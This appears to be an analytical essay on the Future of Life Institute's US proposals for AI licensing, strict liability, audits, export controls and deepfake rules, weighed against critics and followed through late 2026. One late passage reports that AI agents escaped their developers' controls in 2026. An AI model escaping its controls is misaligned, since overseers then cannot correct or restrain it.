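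The two groups wanted a tiered licensing regime like one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would check for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as catastrophic risks such as loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The government would allow an advanced system to be deployed only if its developer could show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks.

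That standard is demanding, and parts of it are vague. A regulator can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, but people disagree about what makes a chatbot fair or ethical. Its breadth probably helped the coalition, since it gave people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction a reason to support the same law.

The letter also made three further proposals:

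- Congress should create a federal body, similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to run the licensing regime.
- The United States should lead talks on international standards, with China and countries that do not develop advanced AI taking part, and aim for binding agreements.
- Lawmakers should give civil society, academics and the public more say in AI policy, so that industry does not dominate it.

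The highway agency is an odd model for licensing, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Tegmark had used better comparisons the day before, when he told a Senate forum that Congress should do for AI what it had done for aircraft and medicines, which need federal approval before they go on sale.

Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, also went further than the letter. He argued that the government should not license "uncontrollable" AI until it was certain that it could keep such systems in check. He meant systems that far exceed people at nearly every mental task, so licensing would initially ban superintelligence.

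### The response to the Senate AI Roadmap

Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published the Senate AI Roadmap on 15 May 2024, after nine forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation but left most of the regulation for Senate committees to work out. Some participants were furious, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the forums "a stalling tactic", as Fortune (2024) reported. FLI's response was more polite. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded the four senators but complained that the United States was far behind Europe.

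A month later, on 17 June, the Future of Life Institute's US Policy Team published *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). The team feared that congressional committees would take too long and that the November election would disrupt their work, so it offered recommendations the committees could turn into bills. Many of these name a bill to amend or a legal definition to change. As a former committee consultant, Klein would have known how useful such detail is, though that doesn't show who drafted the recommendations.

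The Roadmap had favoured regulating AI mainly by how people use it. The team accepted this for specialised systems, since financial regulators can oversee a tool that only does financial prediction. But schools, hospitals, banks and armed forces might all use the same general-purpose model, which makes it hard to say which agency is responsible or which law applies.

The team wanted to require an independent audit and a distribution licence for any model that crossed at least one of several thresholds. Its example thresholds were 10^25 calculations in training, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 2 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) of training data, or a set score on a test of capability or risk. A single threshold would be easier to game, and it could miss dangerous models as training became more efficient.

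The team estimated that fewer than ten existing systems exceeded the computing threshold, which it took from the EU's AI Act. The full list of criteria would have covered more systems. Falcon-180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, would have qualified because it had 180 billion parameters, regardless of how much computing power its developers had used.

Auditors would work for the government or be accredited by it, and they could block a release. The developer would have to prove that its system was safe and of net public benefit. A new federal authority would oversee all this, perhaps starting inside the Commerce or Energy Department so it could begin work sooner. The team also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, including contractors and outsiders, who reported unsafe practices.

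### Who would pay for harm

The June paper gave a legal basis for the strict liability that Klein and Chaudhry had proposed in their cybersecurity brief. US courts can already impose strict liability on "abnormally dangerous" activities. Such an activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The team wanted Congress to classify training a model with more than roughly 10^25 calculations as abnormally dangerous.

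The team argued that catastrophic harm was foreseeable because many AI researchers and company executives had publicly warned of it. It added that training such models was uncommon because only a handful of companies could afford it. The foreseeability claim is in some tension with the team's argument that strict liability was also justified because nobody could anticipate the risks of these models. Both claims can be true if a disaster of some kind is foreseeable but its cause isn't, though a company's lawyers could still dispute this.

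Smaller but still advanced models, above roughly 10^23 calculations, would get a milder rule. If one caused harm, the court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer proved otherwise.

The team also proposed joint and several liability, under which an injured person could recover the full damages from any responsible company, whether it had developed the model, offered access to it or built it into a product. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Victims wouldn't have to trace a fault through a supply chain they can't see.

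Finally, FLI's US team asked Congress to amend Section 230 so that the operator of a generative AI system would count as the provider of whatever the system produced, even in response to a user's prompt. Companies could then no longer argue that they were only hosting someone else's content. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) describes a bill from Blumenthal and Hawley to deny AI Section 230 immunity.

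### Chips, open models and deepfakes

The team backed the ENFORCE Act, a House bill to let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security control exports of AI systems. The team wanted the bill amended so that putting a model's weights online could count as an export. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the controls by publishing the weights.

The team also asked Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to train them on chips that could report their location and shut down in an emergency. The bureau would license exports of high-end chips only if the chips had these features. The team thought this would help against smuggling and might allow looser controls, since the government could permit sales to China for video games while blocking large training clusters. Leading chips already had secure hardware, so the team expected little extra cost. That seems optimistic,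 because its example of a system that met its conditions was an FLI project still under way.

The team wanted the government or approved auditors to test advanced open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, before release. It did not ask for a ban on open models. The tests would assume that users would remove the safeguards and retrain the model for new purposes, and auditors could suspend the release of a model that failed. Developers would have to take "all reasonable measures" to stop people from retraining their models for illegal activities, and would be liable for harm if they didn't. But the paper also describes removing safeguards as trivial once the weights are public, so it is unclear what measures would be enough. A cautious company might well decide never to release its weights. To counter the resulting concentration of power, the team proposed public investment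 in AI models and computing for researchers.

The team proposed civil or criminal liability for people who make and share deepfakes and for the companies whose models generate them. It included the companies because suing users one at a time would never keep up with the number of deepfakes, and there are far fewer developers. Cloud companies would have to cut off customers once they knew those customers were using their services to make harmful deepfakes. The team supported the NO FAKES Act, with changes to clarify developers' liability, and the AI Labeling Act, which would require permanent notices on AI-generated content. It acknowledged that determined people can remove labels and that a fake sexual image still hurts its subject when marked as fake. It wanted watermarks mainly so that victims and courts could identify which model made a deepfake.

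The paper also repeated the nuclear brief's call for a law requiring meaningful human control, and asked Congress to make the Pentagon's chief AI office report on what such control should mean in practice.

On 19 February, the US Policy Team sent the Future of Life Institute's *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with Chaudhry as the contact. The response repeated the cybersecurity brief's proposals for registering large training runs, licensing and strict liability. It added a proposal by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for systems that carry mathematical proofs of their own safety.

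### The case against licensing

Perhaps the most damaging objection came from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who expected licensing to be necessary eventually. Hadfield had co-written a paper on regulating frontier AI, and at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), she argued against starting with licences because nobody yet knew what standards to set. She would first require companies to register their largest models and disclose their training data, size and test results. Regulators could then develop standards from what they learned, and could withdraw a registration if necessary.

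In the June paper, the team partly conceded her point, writing that no established benchmark could measure a model's capacity for hazardous behaviour without extensive testing on several metrics. Yet it wanted developers to prove that their models were safe. Without an agreed test, the outcome would depend heavily on the regulator's judgement, and a cautious regulator might approve nothing. FLI answered that delay was also dangerous because capabilities were advancing faster than legislation. That is a good reason to begin soon, but Hadfield's registry would also have allowed a quick start.

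Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the whole approach at the same event. He counted 434 federal agencies and argued that they should use their existing powers before Congress created new ones. He thought regulators should judge what AI does in medicine or transport, not how companies design it. He argued that licensing would treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent" and that foreign developers would ignore it, citing Falcon as an example. FLI's argument about general-purpose models is a fairly good answer to his point about existing agencies. Its proposed export controls and chip rules would restrain foreign competitors somewhat, but would do little about a capable model that another country had already published.

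In his statement to the Senate forum, Tegmark had also addressed the charge that regulation hurts innovation. He argued that a catastrophe would hurt it more, and pointed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Better oversight could probably have prevented the accident, he wrote, and afterwards the country authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. The example supports good regulation before a disaster, but it weakens his argument by also showing that a licence doesn't guarantee safety and that rules can stifle an industry. The government already licensed reactors in 1979, including this one, and Tegmark partly blamed the industry's decline on expensive rules adopted after the accident.

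The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, one of several critics of licensing, told Bordelon (2024), in *AI apocalypse*, that licences and limits on open models could entrench the leading firms and make it harder for startups to compete. Ben Cumming, FLI's spokesman, rejected this, saying that FLI's lobbying was tiny beside Big Tech's campaign against regulation. The group had spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023. But Mitchell objected to the effects of the rules, which don't depend on who spent more on lobbying. The June paper answers the objection better, arguing that smaller developers would face lighter requirements and could not afford to train the most powerful models anyway.

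A separate objection was that President Biden's October 2023 order had imposed new duties without authorisation from Congress. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made this argument to a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). The order cited the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of large models to report their training plans, security measures and test results. Chilson argued that the act lets presidents increase defence production in an emergency but not supervise an industry indefinitely.

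Chilson was criticising Biden, not FLI, and FLI's main proposals avoid the problem because in them FLI asks Congress to pass laws. The CISA response is more open to the criticism because FLI asked the agency to "require" registration and to establish or support a licensing regime, without identifying a law that would let the agency require registration or establish licensing.

### Licensing, liability and audits in late 2026

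Congress has not enacted a licensing regime, strict liability for AI developers or compulsory independent audits. One bipartisan Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, came fairly close to the US team's ideas on testing but did not become law. According to MacKenzie in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, it would have created a federal office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment.

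Much of the federal argument since then has been about whether states may regulate AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state regulation, and Kleinman said that October that states would have to keep acting until strong federal standards existed. The White House tried again with an executive order that December, then asked Congress to put the moratorium into law, according to a March 2026 commentary by the Future of Life Institute. FLI's US team has therefore had to defend state laws as well as ask for federal ones.

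State laws are less demanding than the regime FLI wanted. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers and require them to report incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as FLI's team had asked Congress to do.

Pressure for federal rules grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls. The Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026) describes a 24 August meeting about these failures and includes a call for mandatory incident reporting because voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Tegmark was still involved, and before the November midterms the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed him as a speaker at a closed briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning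 for lawmakers.

On 10 September 2026 Semafor reported that only one AI safety bill had a realistic chance before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting it, and Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. They had not published the text, so it was unclear whether it would include audits, licences or liability.

The White House has meanwhile moved towards controlling model releases without a new law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that it intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, although it had no specific authority to block the release and no fixed threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June 2026 the administration also put export controls on Mythos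 and on Fable, a version for wider commercial use, Fortune (2026) reported.

Officials also considered an executive order requiring government testing and approval before release. Encode reported that White House adviser Kevin Hassett said companies might have to prove their models safe "just like an FDA drug". Tegmark had made much the same comparison in 2023. But FLI had wanted Congress to set the thresholds in law and independent auditors to judge the models. The Mythos intervention relied instead on Anthropic not wanting to damage its relations with the government further.
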